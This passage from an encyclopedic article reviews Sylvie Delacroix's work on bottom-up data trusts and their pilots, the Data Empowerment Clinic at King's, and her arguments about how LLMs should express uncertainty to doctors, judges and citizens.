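Delacroix and Lawrence concede that the GDPR poses a more serious difficulty. It lets people authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court for them, but does not provide for such a body to exercise their rights of access, portability and erasure, which a trustee would need most. In 2019 the central part of the proposal therefore still needed new legislation. Delacroix and Lawrence think a national legislature could pass it without breaching EU law, because companies' obligations would stay the same. They also note that a company or a contractual scheme would face the same obstacle if it tried to do the trustee's job, so the obstacle is no reason to prefer either to a trust.

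### The first pilots

The Alan Turing Institute and Jesus College Intellectual Forum's *Data Trusts* (2019) records a workshop that Delacroix and Lawrence helped to organise in Cambridge in September 2019. A year later they became co-chairs of the new Data Trusts Initiative, which aimed to move the idea "from concept to real-world application", as Lawrence told the University of Cambridge. Delacroix also served on a data trusts group under the AI Council, which advised the UK government. She contributed to a report that the council and the Ada Lovelace Institute launched in March 2021, according to the University of Birmingham's *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts*.

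The initiative chose three pilots in 2022, with money from the McGovern Foundation. Gardner (2022) describes the plans for two of them. In Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, two architects wanted residents to decide together how local data could help with health, the environment and the town's development. The Born in Scotland pilot, led by Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick, concerned a study of pregnant women and their children. Bell's team asked how a trust could give participants, including young people, a say in how their data was used.

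Neither pilot appears to have led to a working data trust. The Brixham team ran its project through Prospect Brixham, which Companies House's *Company Overview for PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC (14250019)* lists as a community interest company, a type set up for social purposes. The organisation has lasted, and the University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us* names it as a partner in a 2026 project on neighbourhood decisions. But its directors owe their duties to the company, not to the residents whose data it might look after. In Scotland, the University of Edinburgh's *BiS Newsletter Spring 2023* (2023) still described how a trust "might work in the future". The University of Warwick's *Research Outputs* offers an animation and an infographic.

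The General Practice Data Trust produced the most evidence. In May 2021, NHS Digital, which then managed health data in England, announced that it would collect coded patient records from GPs for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, and NHS Digital paused the scheme. Devaney, who led the pilot from the University of Manchester, warned that gaps in the records could bias research because opt-out rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London (Devaney, 2023).

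The episode supports one of Delacroix and Lawrence's main claims, that people can influence a powerful data controller when they act together. Patients could stop the scheme, but without a trustee they had nobody to negotiate for a version they would accept.

*Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2024) reports the Manchester team's findings. The team surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants. People were generally willing to share their records for research that helped the NHS, but they distrusted private companies that would profit from the data, and they wanted to know who would use it and why. Most comments on data trusts were favourable, though some participants feared "a compliant board of trustees". The team recruited patients largely through social media, the local press and its own contacts,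 and the focus groups included many people who knew a lot about healthcare. The results therefore explain why some people opted out, but can't show how many of the million who did so would opt back in if there were a data trust.

The team never aimed to set up a working trust, but Redhead and colleagues recommend that a future one be a charitable incorporated organisation, a type of charity that can sign contracts in its own name. This departs from the 2019 proposal, in which Delacroix and Lawrence's trustee is loyal to the members. A charity's trustees must pursue its purpose for the benefit of the public. If a drug company offered to do valuable research on terms that most members disliked, a loyal trustee would refuse, but a charity's trustees might feel bound to consider the patients whom the research could help. Redhead and colleagues narrow this gap by including "terms acceptable to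 patients" in the charity's suggested purpose.

### Whether they were the world's first

King's College London says Delacroix's work led to "the first data trusts pilots worldwide". But the ODI had completed three pilots by March 2019. They covered parking and heating sensors in the London borough of Greenwich, food waste, and the illegal wildlife trade, according to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*.

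Whether those count as data trusts depends on the definition. The Open Data Institute defined a data trust as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which could cover an arrangement between organisations that want to share sensor readings. Delacroix and Lawrence had complained that people used the word "trust" to market frameworks that had nothing to do with trust law. The Open Data Institute compared its own projects to the prototypes designers build to test an idea.

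King's claim is too broad as it stands, but it is defensible if it means the first pilots of the bottom-up model, in which people pool their own rights. The lack of true legal trusts is a weak reason to dismiss the ODI's pilots, because the 2022 pilots don't seem to have created any either. Dataconomy's *Digital Jersey establishes its first data trust and launches a pilot project* (2023) reports a trust on the Channel Island of Jersey, a separate effort that may have got further.

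### Who would join, and who would pay

Delacroix and Lawrence worry that data trusts might attract mainly people who already understand the risks, and so give more power to those who need it least. They suggest that governments could require large companies to tell users about trusts. Governments could also place people who make no choice in a publicly funded default trust, much as some countries enrol workers in a pension, and remind them often that they can leave. Delacroix and Lawrence warn that this is paternalistic. The NHS scheme also relied on people not opting out, and its failure suggests that many would be suspicious of a default trust, even if its trustee were loyal.

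The University of Manchester team met a related problem when it built a test portal that let patients control how their records were used. *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* reports that the biggest challenge was how much people would need to learn about health data before they could take control of it. Trustees are there to spare members such decisions, so this doesn't quite count against data trusts, but members still need to know enough to choose a trust and to notice when it is serving them badly.

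Leaving a trust can be difficult too, because devices in a shared home often record several people. Delacroix and Lawrence would let each trust set its own rules for separating the data. They leave open what happens when a trustee's carelessness causes harm she can't afford to compensate. She might need insurance, and someone would have to pay for it. They also ask whether the state should fund trustees as it funds doctors, and whether a regulator should set their training and code of conduct. Two years later, the Data Trusts Initiative (2021) still listed accountability and finance among its open research questions.

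In *Bottom-up data trusts*, a short summary for Birmingham's website, Delacroix suggests that data trustees could become a "profession of the 21st Century". She later returned to the idea at King's with a Data Empowerment Clinic, where students gain practical experience of this work. Training can prepare people to be trustees, but they will also need an income that doesn't come from the companies they bargain with.

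## Digital law and language models at King's College London

King's College London announced on 15 January 2024 that Delacroix would be its first Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law, and she moved there from Birmingham that March. King's says Michael Abbott and his family funded the chair, which commemorates a former member of staff who died in 2001. Delacroix said her priority would be "participatory infrastructure", her term for tools and institutions that let people contest algorithmic systems together. Her papers since then have mostly been about large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in reply to prompts.

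Delacroix also spoke about LLMs in a public lecture at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, where she was a Montgomery Fellow in spring 2025. King's College London's *Professor Sylvie Delacroix awarded prestigious Montgomery Fellowship at Dartmouth College* (2025) announced the lecture in February as "Lost in conversation: uncertainty, value-alignment and LLMs". She had given a seminar with almost the same title in November 2024, according to Oxford's talks listing. Dartmouth's recording of the lecture, filmed on 30 April, is titled *The Architecture of Moral Attention*. She probably changed the title after the announcement.

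### The Centre for Data Futures and its clinic

Delacroix's Centre for Data Futures designs and studies ways for people to take part throughout the life of a data-based tool, from the generation of data to the design of the interface (King's College London, *Centre for Data Futures*). In March 2025 the Centre held a conference to draft a manifesto for the government on AI in education (King's College London, *Experts come together to discuss the future of artificial intelligence in education*, 2025). It later published a policy brief with researchers from Sciences Po in Paris and others on protecting the creative industries from the risks of AI.

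The Centre's Data Empowerment Clinic opened on 23 October 2025. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funds both the clinic and Delacroix's research on LLMs. The clinic trains students as "data stewards". King's College London's *New Data Empowerment Clinic launches to tackle 'missing profession'* (2025) describes them as independent professionals who act for a community. Data stewards would include data trustees, as well as people who negotiate for a cooperative or a patients' group that has no trust.

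In *"Data steward" is just one of the missing 21st-century professions*, Delacroix observes that many data protection officers work for organisations but very few professionals represent the people the data is about. She compares stewards to doctors and lawyers and wants universities to build the profession in years rather than decades. One reader replied that a profession needs an association and a statutory code of practice. This matters more now that Delacroix has widened the role, because a steward who only advises members may not owe them the fiduciary duty that a trustee can be taken to court for breaching.

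The clinic's first group had 16 students and three supervisors, according to King's College London's *Student lens*. Suha Mohamed, who runs the clinic, names three sets of partners in *Launching the Data Empowerment Clinic* (2025): school leaders who want families and pupils to have a say over data, an Indigenous health data cooperative, and a worldwide network of people with diabetes who call themselves loopers. Mohamed thinks many earlier attempts to give communities control of data struggled to last because too few people had the skills.

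Sara Wolfe, an Indigenous healthcare provider, is leading the design of the Indigenous cooperative in Toronto. The cooperative would let the community shape health research and decide where resources go. Indigenous people in the city come from all over North America, so its founders can't simply adopt one nation's customs. Students are helping them compare legal structures. The clinic has also produced teaching materials with the Mozilla Foundation, but its partners' projects are still in design and consultation.

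### What a percentage leaves out

Engineers who want an LLM to express uncertainty usually have it report a number. A medical system might report a 70% likelihood of bacterial infection, which helps a doctor decide whether to test further. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) accept such figures in *Beyond Quantification*, but argue that professionals also face non-quantifiable uncertainty, which a probability cannot express, and that people who rely on systems that report only numbers may come to overlook it.

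Their main example is a doctor whose patient keeps returning with vague complaints that change from visit to visit. Domestic abuse is one possible explanation, and the doctor has to decide whether to record that suspicion. A note could alert a colleague or later support the patient in court, but if the patient's partner reads it, he may punish her for talking.

If an LLM estimated a 40% chance of abuse, that would help the doctor. But even if she were certain that abuse was happening in the home, she might still not know whether to write it down or how much weight to give the patient's wish to keep quiet.

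Delacroix and colleagues call doubt "epistemic" when more information could in principle remove it, and "hermeneutic" when people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways. They consider ethical doubt hermeneutic because human values are never finished.

A decision theorist would say that the doctor could estimate the chance that the partner sees the note, score how bad each outcome would be and choose the option with the best expected result. If she is torn between moral theories, the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord have developed ways to weigh those too. Delacroix and colleagues accept that such methods give an individual a principled way to decide. They object that the methods are designed to produce a verdict, and so may cut short the conversations in which a profession works out what it values.

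This is only half convincing. The doctor can't use arithmetic to work out how a breach of trust compares with a missed chance to protect someone, so she needs those conversations before she has any scores to enter. But writing the scores down could also start a conversation, because her colleagues would see where they disagreed.

Delacroix and colleagues also object that an LLM's figures describe groups of patients, while a doctor has to treat an individual. That argument is weaker, since a doctor's own experience also comes from other patients. Their concern about attention is more serious. They think a number leads a doctor to focus on a particular variable, whereas an open question leads her to consider more. A doctor reading a ranked list of stomach disorders may not think to ask about the patient's life at home, and after years of working this way she may lose the ability to notice such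 things. They offer no measurements of this loss.

### How a profession would choose the words

In the abuse case, Delacroix and colleagues want the system to encourage the doctor to look further rather than give her a diagnosis. Their sample message says that the pattern of visits "warrants attention to family dynamics alongside medical symptoms" and suggests giving the patient more time to talk.

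They don't think engineers can write such messages alone, because the right wording depends on professional standards that keep changing. They propose participatory refinement, in which members of a profession decide together how a system should signal uncertainty and keep revising those decisions. For domestic abuse, a team of doctors, ethicists and patient advocates would agree on what triggers the message and on its wording.

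Suppose the first version puts the words "possible domestic abuse" at the top of the patient's file. An advocate points out that some partners can see these files online, so the team moves the message to a screen that only the doctor sees. Some months later, doctors admit they have stopped reading it because it appears for everyone who books four appointments in a month. The team narrows the trigger. In making these changes, the team has had to discuss what it owes a patient who isn't ready to talk. Delacroix and colleagues think such discussions may matter as much as the improved message.

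Under the proposal, a profession might invent a new category of uncertainty. In a school, for example, a "contestability indicator" could show a teacher which comments on an essay about religion concern the writing and which depend on a disputed cultural interpretation. This goes further than letting each doctor adjust her own settings. It also differs from active learning, a standard technique in which people answer questions about selected cases to make a system more accurate. The proposal resembles ensemble contestability, except that people revise how the system presents uncertainty as well as challenging its conclusions.

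Managers usually buy AI to save time, and these meetings take time. Delacroix and colleagues answer that medicine, teaching and judging stay healthy only while practitioners keep questioning the purpose of their work. A hospital with a long waiting list may find that hard to act on. Delacroix and colleagues also don't say who decides when doctors and patient advocates disagree.

### The case for numbers

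One advantage of probabilities is that people can check them. *Finetuning Language Models to Emit Linguistic Expressions of Uncertainty* (2024) describes training LLMs to attach phrases such as "it is unlikely" to their answers. If that phrase stands for 30% confidence, about 30% of the answers that carry it should be correct. If 60% are correct, engineers know the phrase is misleading and by how much. After this training, the phrases matched the models' actual accuracy well.

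Nobody can check the message about family dynamics in this way. Doctors could find it helpful for years even if it pointed them towards the wrong families. A system that raises the subject for some patients and not others also needs a threshold, and the team that sets it will want to know how many victims the system finds and how many families it wrongly puts under suspicion. Participatory refinement therefore needs good probabilities even if the doctor never sees them. Delacroix and colleagues can accept this, since they want systems to express both kinds of doubt.

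In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), researchers gave people an LLM's answers to medical questions and showed some of them numbers indicating how uncertain the system was. Twenty-one participants who saw the numbers still didn't verify the answers, and several people complained that they couldn't tell where the numbers came from. The result supports Delacroix's view that communicating doubt takes as much care as calculating it. But a clearer explanation of the numbers might solve the problem without any participatory process.

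*Beyond Quantification* reports no test of that process. In an interview with Annie Flynn (2026), also titled *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix imagined a GP flagging an answer that had dangerously left out key diagnostic tools, then working out with other GPs how the system should signal that an answer may be incomplete. In Flynn's *Inside 'RSS: Data Science and Artificial Intelligence'* (2026), Neil Lawrence, a co-author of the paper and editor-in-chief of the journal that published it, presents it as an invitation to discussion. He concedes that participatory methods are slower at first, but expects them to prevent serious mistakes. A King's seminar in February 2026 presented early findings about ethically loaded conversations with LLMs, though its announcement doesn't mention members of a profession refining a system together. No results for or against the method have been published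 yet.

### Doctors who already use LLMs

In an article for King's College London, Delacroix describes a real GP, whom she calls Emily. After an appointment, Emily had a nagging feeling that she had overlooked something. Her colleagues were too busy to disturb, so she talked it through with ChatGPT on her way home. She worked out what was bothering her and felt more confident.

Delacroix says the conversation worked because ChatGPT expressed uncertainty in a way that helped Emily reflect, but one anecdote can't establish that. Delacroix doesn't say whether Emily had overlooked something, and a system that only reassured her could have produced the same feeling. Still, Emily wasn't asking for a fact, so how often ChatGPT gets medical facts right would be a poor measure of whether it served her well.

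In 2025 Delacroix co-wrote two articles for the British medical journal *The BMJ* on how generative AI changes consultations and what skills clinicians need to use it. She and her co-authors describe "triadic care", in which the clinician, the patient and the AI system all shape the consultation. They want interfaces to have "tinkerability", so that clinicians can experiment with them and adapt them as a group, including how uncertainty is shown. A doctor comparing diagnostic tools may need a warning that the list is incomplete, while someone in Emily's position may be better served by "humility markers", phrases that invite her to think further.

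An editorial published with the series said that success depended on robust governance. Delacroix and two of her co-authors replied in a letter, "Regulation Cannot Fix Poor Design". She accepts that regulation is necessary, but fears that companies will settle their designs before it arrives, and that doctors who wait for it will lose their chance to influence those designs.

Her worry about timing is reasonable, but doctors can change only what a company lets them adjust. Data trustees would at least have GDPR rights to bargain with. Doctors have no comparable right to change a company's interface, and they may need regulation to get one.

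### Judges and citizens

Judges use LLMs too. Lord Justice Birss, a Court of Appeal judge in England, asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put its paragraph in a judgment. He said he knew it was right because he had been about to write the same thing.

Delacroix is interested in cases where the judge doesn't know the answer. In the PhilPeople abstract of *Moral Perception and Uncertainty Expression in LLM-Augmented Judicial Practice* (2025), she rejects the idea that judging is only about assessing and containing uncertainty. If it were, an LLM that could reliably quantify its uncertainty would be a formidable assistant.

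Suppose a judge is trying a woman who sheltered a migrant family, and he learns from an LLM that courts have convicted 95% of similar defendants. The figure is useful to the woman's lawyer, but it may make the case look settled to the judge, even though something about this defendant could reveal a consideration that earlier courts missed. In her first book, Delacroix argued that people keep law binding by weighing its demands against morality in cases like this one. On that view, if LLMs discouraged judges from doing so, they would damage law's binding force as well as individual verdicts.

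In *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, Janna van Grunsven (2026) also approaches AI in the courts through moral perception, which concerns what judges notice. She acknowledges that few legal philosophers do this, but thinks it helps explain what is at stake when AI does legal work.

Defendants also need certainty. They need to know what the law requires before they act, and two people who did the same thing shouldn't get different verdicts because one judge was in a more reflective mood. Encouraging judges to doubt is safer if they also have to explain publicly why they departed from earlier cases.

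In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix (2025) turns from professionals to citizens. She discusses "transitional conversational spaces", where people can explore tentative thoughts before defending them in public. She believes digital platforms are eroding these spaces and that specialised LLM interfaces could help rebuild them.

A man might feel uneasy about a plan to close a hostel on his street without being able to say why. If he posts his half-formed thought online, strangers may attack it or recruit him to their side. An LLM designed as Delacroix proposes would let him explore the thought first. By expressing doubt, it would discourage him from trusting it too much and leave him room to work out what he thinks.

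He could talk to a neighbour instead. CPAI's *Conversational AI and Democratic Renewal*, the abstract of a talk that makes much the same case, points out that people can redesign how an LLM expresses uncertainty, which they can't do with one another. It adds that communities would be practising democracy by working out the design together. But Lawrence notes that AI systems, unlike people, have no reputation to lose, and thinks this can lead to overconfident answers. The man may also never learn from an LLM that the woman across the road depends on the hostel. The interfaces would do more for democracy if their users went on to talk to each other, and researchers could follow users to find out whether they do.

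"Structural Uncertainty and the Conditions of Transformative Agency", which the philosophy journal *Topoi* had accepted by 2026, gives these arguments a common basis. Transformative agency is the capacity to see that existing ways of understanding a situation have become inadequate, and to act on that insight. Delacroix argues that people can lose this capacity if the conversations around them change. Structural uncertainty is the quality of those surroundings that keeps established ideas open to question. A hospital ward could lack it if the junior doctors never heard a senior colleague say "I'm not sure", even if they all had private doubts.

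### The inaugural lecture and AI agents

Delacroix had an inaugural lecture at the University of Birmingham, which the university listed for October 2022. King's scheduled another, "The Black Holes of Ethical Life", for 25 November 2026. The black holes are habits, which people rarely see directly and mostly infer from how they behave. In the abstract, in King's *Inaugural Lecture with Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, she calls critical agency "a fragile achievement" and says that digital environments are reshaping the habits it depends on.

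The Centre is also building interfaces, she says, that give communities a reason to keep refining how systems express uncertainty. She says she would welcome better systems, but her first aim is to sustain the practices through which a community decides what matters to it. That makes success harder to measure. A group of GPs could spend two years refining an LLM without making it more accurate and still achieve her aim if they kept arguing seriously about what patients need.

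The Centre is now turning to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It has planned a one-day event for February 2027, "Who sets the agent's remit?", on how people could question and change what agents are allowed to do. King's College London's March 2027 event, *AI and Democratic Revival*, includes a panel on how to get beyond "participation theatre".

Delacroix and colleagues had already warned in *Beyond Quantification* that poorly expressed doubts would compound as AI agents passed work to one another. In their abuse example, a doctor reads the message about her patient's visits and decides what to do. If one agent instead reviewed the records and another sent referral letters, a letter about a domestic abuse service could reach the patient's home, and her partner, before any doctor had seen the message. To prevent that, someone would have to decide in advance which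 letters an agent may send without asking, and patients who live with violent partners would know better than most which letters those should be.
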